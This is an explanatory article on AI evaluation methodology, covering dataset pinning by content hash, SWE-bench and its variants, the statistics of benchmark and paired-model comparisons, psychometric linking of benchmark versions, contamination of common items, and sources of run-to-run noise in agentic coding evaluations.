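# Pinned datasets and task-driven runs in AI evaluation: reproducibility, contamination and comparable scores

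## What an evaluation holds fixed and what it lets vary

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it an input, applies a rule to its output, and reports a score. Developers run evaluations to check whether a new version of a model performs better than the old one. Buyers use the scores to choose between products, and safety teams use them to track abilities that could become dangerous.

Two common ways to set up an evaluation are pinned datasets and task-driven runs, and many evaluations use both at once. A pinned dataset is a set of samples fixed at an identifiable version, so that later runs use the same items. In a task-driven run, the system acts in an environment over several steps, editing files or running commands, and a verifier scores the outcome.

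The choice of what to hold fixed and what to let vary affects reproducibility, comparability and contamination. An evaluation is reproducible if repeating it on the same model gives the same score within known noise. Two scores are comparable if any difference between them comes from the models and not from the evaluation. Contamination is the system's access to test samples or their solutions, through training or during the run.

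### The parts of an evaluation

A sample is one item of an evaluation: a question with its reference answer, or one task instance. The model is the system under test. The harness is the software that gives the model prompts and tools, runs its loop and determines when it stops. The environment is the set of files, software, services, network access and computing resources the model works with. The verifier is the procedure that determines whether the model did the task, and a scoring rule combines many verdicts into one number.

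Terms differ between developers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a sample a "task", each attempt at it a "trial" and the verifier a "grader". Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". Prime Intellect, whose software packages environments for training and testing, divides an evaluation more coarsely into a taskset (what the model has to do), a harness (how it does it) and a runtime (where). Any taskset can then run under any compatible harness. This is convenient, but changing the harness produces a slightly different evaluation under the same taskset's name.

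Even the scoring rule can change a result a great deal while the model's behavior stays the same. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools, has a 75% chance of succeeding at a task on a single try, a measure called pass@1. If trials are independent, the chance that three in a row all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, as Anthropic calculates, and the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

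### One bug as a question and as a task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a bug report from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-made sample. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` because the program used the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

An evaluator could turn this into a dataset row. The input would be the user's report, followed by the question of why the call fails. The reference answer might be "On this input, the function reads `kern` before setting it." The harness sends the input once and collects one reply. A second model then judges whether the reply matches the reference.

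The same bug can also be a task, and OpenAI's example has this form. It takes more machinery:

1. The evaluator starts a container, an isolated copy of a computer's software, from a stored image. The image holds Python, the libraries that SymPy needs, and the SymPy repository as it stood before the fix.
2. The harness gives the model the user's report and tools for reading and editing the code. The model does not see the tests.
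3. The model works until it declares itself finished or reaches a limit on turns, time or money.
4. The verifier runs the tests. One of them checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` now returns the right expression. Others check that everything which worked before still works.

| Part | The bug as a question | The bug as a task |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Report, question, reference answer | Report, repository at one commit, tests |
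| Harness | One prompt, one reply | A loop with tools and a stopping rule |
| Environment | None | Container, libraries, processor, memory, perhaps a network |
| Verifier | A judging model | The test run |
| Scoring rule | Share of correct answers | Share of resolved tasks |

The two forms measure different abilities. A model can explain the crash correctly and then write a patch that breaks something else. The task also has many more conditions that can change between runs.

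Both forms fit the same data format. *Datasets*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the fields of a sample in Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. Only the input is mandatory. A reference answer, a sandbox (an isolated environment), files to copy into it and a setup script are all optional. One row of a table can therefore hold either version of the `kernS` bug.

Verifiers come in several types:

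- Tests run the code that the model wrote and check its behavior.
- A state check inspects what the run left behind, for example whether a flight reservation exists in the database after an agent has announced a booking.
- An answer match compares the reply with a reference string, either exactly or by a pattern.
- A judging model reads free text against a reference or a list of criteria, though its verdict on the same text can vary.
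- Human graders set the standard for calibrating the judging models, but they are slow and expensive.
- A transcript check looks at how the model worked, such as the tools it called or the number of turns it took.

If a second model judges the outputs, an evaluator who wants repeatable scores also has to hold that model's version and prompt fixed.

### How pinning works

Pinning a dataset means referring to it by an identifier that cannot later point to different content. The strictest such identifier is a content hash, a short string computed from the data itself, so that even a small change in the data gives a completely different string. Anyone who downloads the data can recompute the hash and check that it matches. *Image digests*, a page in the documentation for the container software Docker, describes the usual kind of hash, SHA-256.

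A commit hash in Git, the version-control system used for most public code, works similarly and identifies one state of a whole repository. An immutable snapshot is a stored copy that its host promises never to overwrite. The user has to trust the host, because a date or version number alone can't be used to check the content.

A dataset's name alone doesn't pin its contents, because the owner can change the data published under that name. Hugging Face hosts a large share of public datasets, and its loading function accepts a `revision`, which its *Datasets documentation* defines as a tag, a branch or a commit hash. Only the commit hash pins the data. Code that omits `revision` doesn't specify a version, and the documentation's own example uses `main`, a branch that changes with every new commit.

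Default settings often leave datasets unpinned. On Langfuse, a platform for testing applications that use language models, every edit to a dataset creates a new version with its own timestamp, but a program that requests the dataset gets the latest version by default (Mayerhofer, 2025, *Dataset Item Versioning*). At that time, Langfuse recorded the version each experiment used, but users could not yet run an experiment on an older one. Mayerhofer's *Run Experiments on Versioned Datasets* (2026) announced that option two months later.

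Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, has the same default. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script, and a dataset as a collection of tasks. Each published task or dataset has a digest (a content hash), a revision number and optional tags. According to Harbor, a user who adds a published task to a dataset gets the newest version unless the command names a tag, revision or digest. Meridian Labs' *Datasets*, which documents a package for running Harbor datasets in Inspect, also gives "latest" as the default and shows how to replace it with a digest.

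Some registries are stricter. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations for Inspect, keeps a register of evaluations hosted in other people's repositories and accepts an entry only if it gives the full 40-character commit hash. A row in the registry of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, can include a readable name and version number as well as a commit hash and a list of task identifiers. Including both the version number and the hash seems sensible, because people can refer to the version number while software uses the hash to fetch the right commit.

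A container image tag can also point to different versions over time. Docker's *Building best practices* gives the example of `alpine:3.21`, a tag for a small Linux system. The tag might point to version 3.21.1 today and 3.21.4 three months later, because publishers move their tags to deliver updates. Adding a digest after the name pins the exact image. The user then no longer gets automatic security fixes, which matters for a product but much less for a benchmark that runs in isolation.

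Pinning a file does not pin what the file refers to. For example, a sample configuration file from Harbor identifies its container image by tag. The file's hash depends on the text of the tag, not on the image, so it stays the same when the publisher moves the tag to a new image. Similarly, a recipe for building an image may specify its base image by digest but then install packages from the internet, so a fresh build will often pick up newer packages. It is safer to build the image once, distribute it, and refer to it by digest.

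Even then, two laboratories that cite the same digest may run different images, because one digest can identify a list of images for different processor types, each with its own digest.

### SWE-bench, a fixed list of tasks

The two approaches overlap in SWE-bench, a dataset that anyone can download and in which every row is a task that a model carries out in an environment. Several versions of it appear throughout the literature on agent evaluation.

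For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and nothing broke during installation. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced by the fix, since a solver could hardly guess its name. That left 2,294 tasks.

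Each row contains the issue text, the name of the repository, the commit that the fix builds on, the fix, and the tests. It also lists which tests must go from fail to pass and which must keep passing. The row refers to the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, but does not contain it. Because a project's owners can rewrite or delete its history, Jimenez and colleagues made their own copies of all the repositories on the day they collected the tasks.

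The environments were less firmly fixed than the list of tasks. The SWE-bench team wrote one set of installation instructions for each release of a library, because one per task was too much work and one per repository was too coarse. OpenAI later found that the environments could be hard to set up reliably, so tests sometimes failed regardless of what the model had done. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team moved the benchmark to containers in 2024.

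They released SWE-bench Verified at the same time. For this, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original samples. Three of them rated each sample from 0 to 3 for vague issue text and for tests that reject valid solutions, and the most severe rating counted. OpenAI dropped every sample with a rating of 2 or more, as well as those with other major problems, 68.3% in all. From the 540 or so that remained it kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour, and filled the rest of the 500 places at random. (Later audits found that many defects had survived.)

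SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a separate benchmark that follows the same pattern. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built it from pairs of consecutive commits in 41 repositories, leaving out changes of ten lines or fewer. The average reference solution has 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines and 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Engineers built a container for each task by hand, ran the tests several times, and discarded tasks with unstable results. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Each task comes with written requirements and, where the tests expect particular function names, a list of those names.

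The 1,865 tasks fall into three groups. The public set has 731. Another 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups, and it publishes only the scores for these. It holds back the remaining 858 entirely, to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

### Reproducible scores that do not compare

A repeatable score can still be useless for comparing models, because it also depends on the harness. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early harness that searched for relevant files and pasted them into the prompt. With CodeR, a later and more elaborate harness, it solved 28.3%, as OpenAI pointed out.

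Rerunning either harness with the same model and the same 300 tasks should give a score close to the original, so both scores can be reproducible. But a reader who saw 2.7% for one model and 28.3% for another would conclude that the second was ten times better, when in this case both scores come from the same model. Pinning the samples does not prevent this mistake. The SWE-bench leaderboard now has a default view in which every model runs in the same minimal harness, which removes this difference but does not show what a model might do with better tools.

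A benchmark can also change in smaller ways while keeping the same name. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified on 484 of the 500 samples, the ones it could validate on its own systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also carries a notice that the group significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. The missing samples can shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, but the new harness could plausibly have a larger effect.

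Scores can also be comparable without being reproducible. Two models working on the same live website on the same afternoon face nearly the same conditions, so their scores can be compared. A year later, the website has changed and nobody can repeat either run.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in a benchmark's samples, environment or verifier, or in what a fixed sample measures, while the benchmark keeps the same name. Pinning the samples completely prevents changes to them but does little about the other three kinds of drift.

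Dataset maintainers correct answers, reword questions and remove bad items. In an example by Mayerhofer, a team tests a system on ten items, finds a mistake in the ninth reference answer, corrects it and runs a new test. Mayerhofer describes the two experiments as comparable because the platform records the dataset version used in each. That record alone is not enough to compare the scores, because with ten items, one corrected answer can move the score by ten points with no change in the system.

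## The statistics of fixed, changed and overlapping sample sets

In a set of 500 items, correcting one answer moves the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, well below the noise in most evaluations. A revision that changes 50 items could move it by up to 10 points. An evaluator needs to know the size of the noise to judge whether a change is real, and that size depends on what the score is meant to describe.

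### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes two quantities that are usually both called "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed items of one benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar items that the benchmark could have included.

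Both have the same point estimate. Suppose a model has a chance pᵢ of solving item i on any one trial. The evaluator runs K trials on each of n items, averages the results within each item, and then averages over the items. The uncertainty of that number is what differs, because it has two sources, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates. One is the model's inconsistency on a given item, which for right-or-wrong answers averages W = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The other is the luck of which items the benchmark contains, which depends on V, the variance of pᵢ across items. The variance of the score is then:

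- for benchmark accuracy, W / (nK)
- for generalized accuracy, (V + W/K) / n

The first formula has no V because the items are fixed, so there is no luck in their selection.

To estimate the generalized figure, an evaluator divides the variance of the n item averages by n. The benchmark figure requires at least two trials per item. The evaluator computes the variance between trials of the same item (dividing by K − 1), averages it over all items, and divides by nK. A cruder method is to run the whole benchmark K times and measure the spread of the totals. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated both methods with 100 items and five runs, and the cruder estimate had about 500 times the variance of the other.

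Miller uses a convenient example in which the chances pᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. For 500 such items, the standard errors in percentage points come out as follows:

| Trials per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 |

NIST applied the distinction to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary. Running more trials per item narrowed the generalized intervals. A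 generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability, narrowed them further but required extra assumptions.

NIST also points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This can happen when one model is good at a topic that happens to be common in the benchmark. Its lead on those items is real and will recur on every rerun, but it might shrink on a new sample of items.

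Wang argues that the fixed set matters in itself only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems, and that people otherwise care about the underlying ability. Wang therefore says the Terminal-Bench paper was wrong to base its confidence intervals only on variation between runs. NIST lets evaluators choose which of the two to report, but wants them to state their choice. NIST's position seems more practical for tracking versions of a product, because a company that checks whether an update breaks any of 300 known customer requests cares about exactly those requests.

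The same choice comes up with verifiers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, calculates a reliability coefficient for the ratings of three judging models. The coefficient is 0.93 if the three are treated as a sample of possible judges and 0.98 if they are treated as a fixed panel, but the higher figure applies only to that panel.

On SWE-bench Verified, "similar items" means the tasks that OpenAI's selection procedure would produce if repeated, so generalized accuracy does not cover software work in general.

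The formulas above assume that the items are independent, but many are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may fail several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. SWE-bench tasks from the same code repository probably resemble each other too, so the simple formula may well make the benchmark's scores look too precise.

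### Why shared items sharpen a comparison

Most readers of a score want to compare it with another. If two models answered the same items, a hard item lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference between them.

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of models A and B on item i. The difference between their averages is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ, so its variance is

(var A + var B − 2 cov) / n

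where the covariance, cov, is positive if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If each model answers its own separate draw of n items, the covariance term disappears.

Suppose that A solves 350 of 500 items (70%), B solves 365 (73%), and the correlation between their item scores is 0.6. The results might look like this:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 317 | 33 |
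| A fails | 48 | 102 |

The variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), which gives 0.210 for A and 0.197 for B. On separate sets, the standard error of the difference is √(0.407/500), or about 2.9 points. On a shared set, the covariance is 0.6 × √(0.210 × 0.197) = 0.122, and the standard error falls to √((0.407 − 0.244)/500), or about 1.8 points.

The two models agree on 419 items, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 81. B wins 48 of these and A wins 33. This does not establish that B is better, because the 95% interval for its lead runs from −0.5 to 6.5 points. An evaluator would need about 1,420 shared items, or about 3,550 separate items for each model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of three points.

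Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example that comes to 969. The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two models, but variances of 1/12 for each model and a covariance of 1/24 give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. However, the example also leaves out inconsistency between trials, so a benchmark with one right-or-wrong trial per question will usually need more than 727 questions.

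Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. The standard error in the example would then be 2.0 points.

Revised benchmarks often keep some items and replace others. Suppose A ran on version 1 and B on version 2, both versions have n items, and version 2 keeps a share f of the old ones. If the replacements come from the same population, only the kept items contribute covariance, and the variance becomes (var A + var B − 2f × cov)/n. Another option is to ignore the replaced items and compare the models on the common ones. With the numbers from the example, the standard errors in points are:

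| Share of items kept | Using all items | Using common items only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | no comparison |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

At 80% overlap, dropping the replaced items doesn't reduce precision. It also protects the comparison if the replacements are harder than the originals, which an evaluator can't easily rule out in advance. NIST found only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond and the difficulty for the 22 models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, so a revision that changed the mix of subjects would also shift scores.

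All of this requires results for each item, because readers can't calculate the covariance from a leaderboard that publishes only totals. Wang asks maintainers to release item-level results, ideally with several trials per item.

### What repeated trials can and cannot repair

Repeated trials reduce the noise from a model's inconsistency on a given item. In Miller's example, where item difficulties are evenly spread, running two trials per item instead of one cuts the variance of the generalized estimate by a third, and running four cuts it by half. More trials can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

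Repeats help more when the evaluator also pairs the results, because pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty. For two models that score near 50% on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest gap an unpaired comparison with one trial each can detect is 11 points. Either pairing the results or averaging repeated trials reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

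In another of Wang's examples, two training runs start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) and are evaluated on SWE-bench Verified during training. A paired test with one attempt per task gives a z-score of 1.7, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raises the z-score to 3.5.

Repeated trials can also produce the kind of pair that NIST describes. If two models each attempt 500 items ten times, with difficulties spread as in Miller's example and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.5 for generalized accuracy. A 2.5-point lead would then be significant only for benchmark accuracy.

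Whether to spend a budget on more trials or more items depends on the benchmark. NIST gives the example of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, so new questions would add more information. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, the models were less consistent on each question, so repeats would be more useful.

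Some evaluators try to avoid the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against this. For example, a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. Its answers to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single trial at the original temperature. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

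An average over trials can hide differences that matter in practice. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 10% of the time, and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a reliable verifier can check each attempt and the model can retry many times, the first will eventually solve every problem.

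Repeating a run doesn't correct a wrong reference answer or a test that rejects valid solutions. A model that has memorized an answer can recall it on every trial, so repeats only give a more precise estimate of an inflated score. Repeats with one prompt and one judging model also miss the variation across prompts and judges. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

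### Splitting a change in score

When both the model and the benchmark have changed, even a very precise difference mixes two effects. Write S(m, v) for the score of model m on version v of an evaluation. The change from an old model on the old version to a new model on the new version splits exactly into two parts:

S(m2,v2) − S(m1,v1) = [S(m2,v2) − S(m1,v2)] + [S(m1,v2) − S(m1,v1)]

The first bracket is the model part: two models on the same version. The second is the evaluation part: the same model on two versions. Some invented numbers show how this works:

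| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 67% |
| New model | 68% | 71% |

On version 2 of the benchmark, the new model scores 71% and the old model scores 67%, a gain of four points. A developer who compares the 71% with the old model's published 62%, which came from the earlier version, will announce a gain of nine points, five of which come from the change in the benchmark.

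The split can also compare the two models on version 1, which makes the model part 68 − 62 = 6 points and the evaluation part 71 − 68 = 3 points. The two answers differ because the revision raised the old model's score by five points and the new model's by only three. Perhaps the maintainers repaired some tests that had rejected valid solutions, and the new model already passed more of those tests. Either order is valid, but a report should say which version it used to compare the models.

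Both parts are noisy. If version 2 has 500 items and the models' item scores correlate at 0.6, the 95% interval for the four-point model part runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points. The evaluation part covers everything that changed between the versions, including the samples, the verifier, the harness and the time limits. To find out which of these mattered, an evaluator has to change them one at a time.

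The calculation depends on S(m1,v2), the old model's score on the new version. Evaluators can get this score by backfilling, which means rerunning older models on the current version. Sometimes that is impossible, for example because a company has withdrawn the old model. Evaluators can still compare the models on items that are identical in both versions if the old item-level results survive and the harness and environment haven't changed.

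### Linking two versions through common items

Exam designers have had a similar problem for about a century, because last year's candidates can't sit this year's paper. Federiakin (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that the same score on two different sets of items stands for different levels of ability. The usual remedy is to include some of the same items, called anchor items, in both versions and use them to put both on one scale. Federiakin suggests aligning AI leaderboards in this way.

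The method generally relies on item response theory, which gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

so a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty of an item has a 50% chance. Only the difference θ − b matters. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and software often places it at the average ability of whichever group took the test.

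Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, show how to correct for this. In their example, two groups take different versions that share 20 items. The average difficulty of those items is 0.76 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. Since the items are the same, the gap must come from the scales' different zero points. The second group was more able, which made the items look easier. Adding 0.76 − 0.43 = 0.33 to every ability and difficulty from the second group puts everything on the first group's scale, so an ability of 1.00 in the second group becomes 1.33.

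More elaborate formulas also give each item a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. The two scales can then differ in their units as well, so the correction includes a multiplication.

These calculations rest on assumptions that AI evaluations can easily violate:

- **One ability.** Both the Rasch formula and the version with discrimination put all models in one order, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains: a model with higher ability should have a better chance on every item. Real models also differ in which items suit them.
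- **Enough test takers.** Cook and Eignor report that the SAT, the American college admissions test, used 2,500 to 3,000 examinees per item, with 1,800 to 2,000 as an acceptable minimum. AI benchmarks often have tens of thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models to calibrate them with, according to *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026).
- **Representative anchors.** The common items should match the whole test in content and difficulty, and Cook and Eignor's rule of thumb is that they should make up at least 20% of its length.
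- **Anchors at the right level.** *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrates anchor items on a panel of reference models, and warns that estimates become poor for models outside the panel's range. If a new model solves nearly every anchor, the anchors can't show how much better it is.

Even a good link may not make two scores interchangeable. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reserves "equating" for links that do, and lists six requirements. The two versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. It must not matter to any test taker which version they take. The conversion must be the same whichever group the evaluator uses to estimate it, and it must work in both directions.

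Moses describes these as ideals that real tests rarely fully meet. In AI evaluation, a new harness or a longer time limit breaks the requirement of equal conditions even if the items stay the same. Cook and Eignor add that equating can handle only minor differences in difficulty. This rules out most successor benchmarks, because developers usually make them harder on purpose.

AI evaluators can link different groups of items by giving them to the same models, an option that human testing rarely offers. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item, so the models can serve as the link. Two versions of a benchmark can also be linked by running the same models on both. A person may remember questions from the first sitting, but a model with fixed weights and no memory between runs will not.

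*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses shared models to link whole benchmarks. It fits 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with a formula much like the one above, using a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The WinoGrande benchmark fixes the zero point and the unit.

The result broadly matches people's impressions of which models are stronger. It fits less well where models specialize. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that did not use the same harness for every model. By Moses's standard this is a link between different tests, useful for studying long-term trends but too imprecise to judge a gap of two or three points.

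### When common items leak or change

Linking through common items works only if those items are equally difficult for both groups. The *equate Package Vignette*, which documents equating software, describes this as an assumption that the common items capture all of the difference in ability between the groups. Anything else that makes the items easier for one group will therefore look like higher ability.

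To see how large the error can be with Cook and Eignor's numbers, suppose that five of the 20 common items leak and the newer models learn the answers, so that each of the five looks 1.2 units easier than it should. The average difficulty in the second group falls by 5 × 1.2 / 20 = 0.30, from 0.43 to 0.13. The linking constant rises from 0.33 to 0.63, so the newer models' estimated ability is 0.30 units too high. For a model near 50%, that adds about seven percentage points. The link also makes all the new items look harder than they are, although none of them leaked.

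Edits to common items can cause the same error in either direction. If maintainers loosen an overly strict test, the item becomes easier for every model, but the link overestimates the newer models' ability. If they remove a hint, the link underestimates it. It is safer to treat an edited item as new and leave it out of the link.

Evaluators can check whether items have shifted in difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for translated benchmarks. For each language, the analysis aligns the scale with English, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. It then tests every other item for a remaining shift in difficulty, correcting for the large number of tests. An evaluator could compare two versions of a benchmark, or two generations of models, in the same way.

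But this kind of check can only find items whose difficulty has changed relative to the others. Common items have usually been public for longer than any others in the benchmark, so newer models may have been trained on all of them. If that makes every common item look easier by the same amount, no item stands out, and the shift looks like higher ability. To detect it, an evaluator needs items that the newer models cannot have been trained on.

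## Experiments that repeat the same tasks under different conditions

Leaks and edits change what the test items measure. A score can also change when the items stay the same, because the model's random choices, the machine, the harness or the hosting company's servers differ between runs. Several experiments keep the items fixed and vary one of these conditions, which gives a rough idea of how many points each can shift a score.

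### Running the same agent ten times

The simplest experiment repeats the same tasks without changing the conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories (full records of what an agent wrote and what its tools returned).

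Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in the R2E-Gym harness, but its single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation is a better guide to the variation between runs than the range, which grows with the number of runs. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, roughly what the formula for benchmark accuracy predicts for 500 tasks with one trial each.

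With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by three points or more about one time in six. A developer who runs the old and new versions once each could easily mistake such a difference for progress. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points in accuracy on these 500 tasks, and 36 runs of each for a gain of one point.

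Total scores vary less between runs than results on individual tasks, because tasks that switch from fail to pass offset tasks that switch from pass to fail. In *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early harness, six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet GPT-4 solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the evaluators reset the software to an identical state each time.

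Scores on a pinned set of questions also vary between runs. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on the same 150 math problems at a temperature of 0.7 and got scores from 81.3% to 86.0%. The scores differed by at least three points in 22% of the pairs of runs, although a paired test on the individual problems correctly found no significant difference in any pair. This experiment comes from a small company and covers only one model. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which would shrink to about 0.9 with 500 such problems. The smaller figure is below the median in the SWE-bench experiment, though the models and their accuracy also differed.

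### Why noise remains at temperature zero

Some of the noise is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random from a weighted list of options. At temperature zero it should always pick the most probable token, so every run should be identical.

In practice, runs still differ at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues compared temperature zero with each model's recommended setting in all six pairs of model and harness, and the standard deviation was not lower at zero in any of them. It was higher in four, though ten runs are too few to tell whether the increase is real.

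This happens because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the small difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

A model answering a question may word its reply differently and still reach the same answer, but for an agent, a different word can lead to a different command, whose output then influences every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python library for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with a plan to "search for" a class, and the second with a plan to "check" the source code. The first searched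 a single file and inserted new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Such splits usually happen early. For the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two harnesses, the first difference came at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero, both a tiny fraction of the way through the run.

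At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's average score in that harness also fell, from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the average for another model, Devstral-2, hardly changed. This supports Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

### Memory limits

The size of the computer an agent works on can also affect the result. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment that began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

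Software that runs containers has two settings for a resource such as memory: a guaranteed allocation, which it reserves for a container in advance, and a hard limit, above which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommends one amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic's system used that amount for both settings, so a container that exceeded it even briefly could be killed in the middle of a task. The company that ran containers for the official leaderboard allowed temporary excess, so the same specification led to different test conditions.

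Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1x) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reports these results for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points or less, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

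Increasing resources from 1x to about 3x mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway.

Between 3x and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, this would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest probably comes from agents using the extra memory to solve tasks in ways the tighter limits had ruled out.

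One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing Python's large data-science libraries. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the test favors agents that use little memory or agents that make good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable things to test, but they can produce different rankings.

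Anthropic recommends specifying both settings for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in memory use, but narrow enough that scores at the two settings agree within noise. This is sensible if the evaluator runs enough trials, because with only a few, the noise is so large that almost any two settings will appear to agree.

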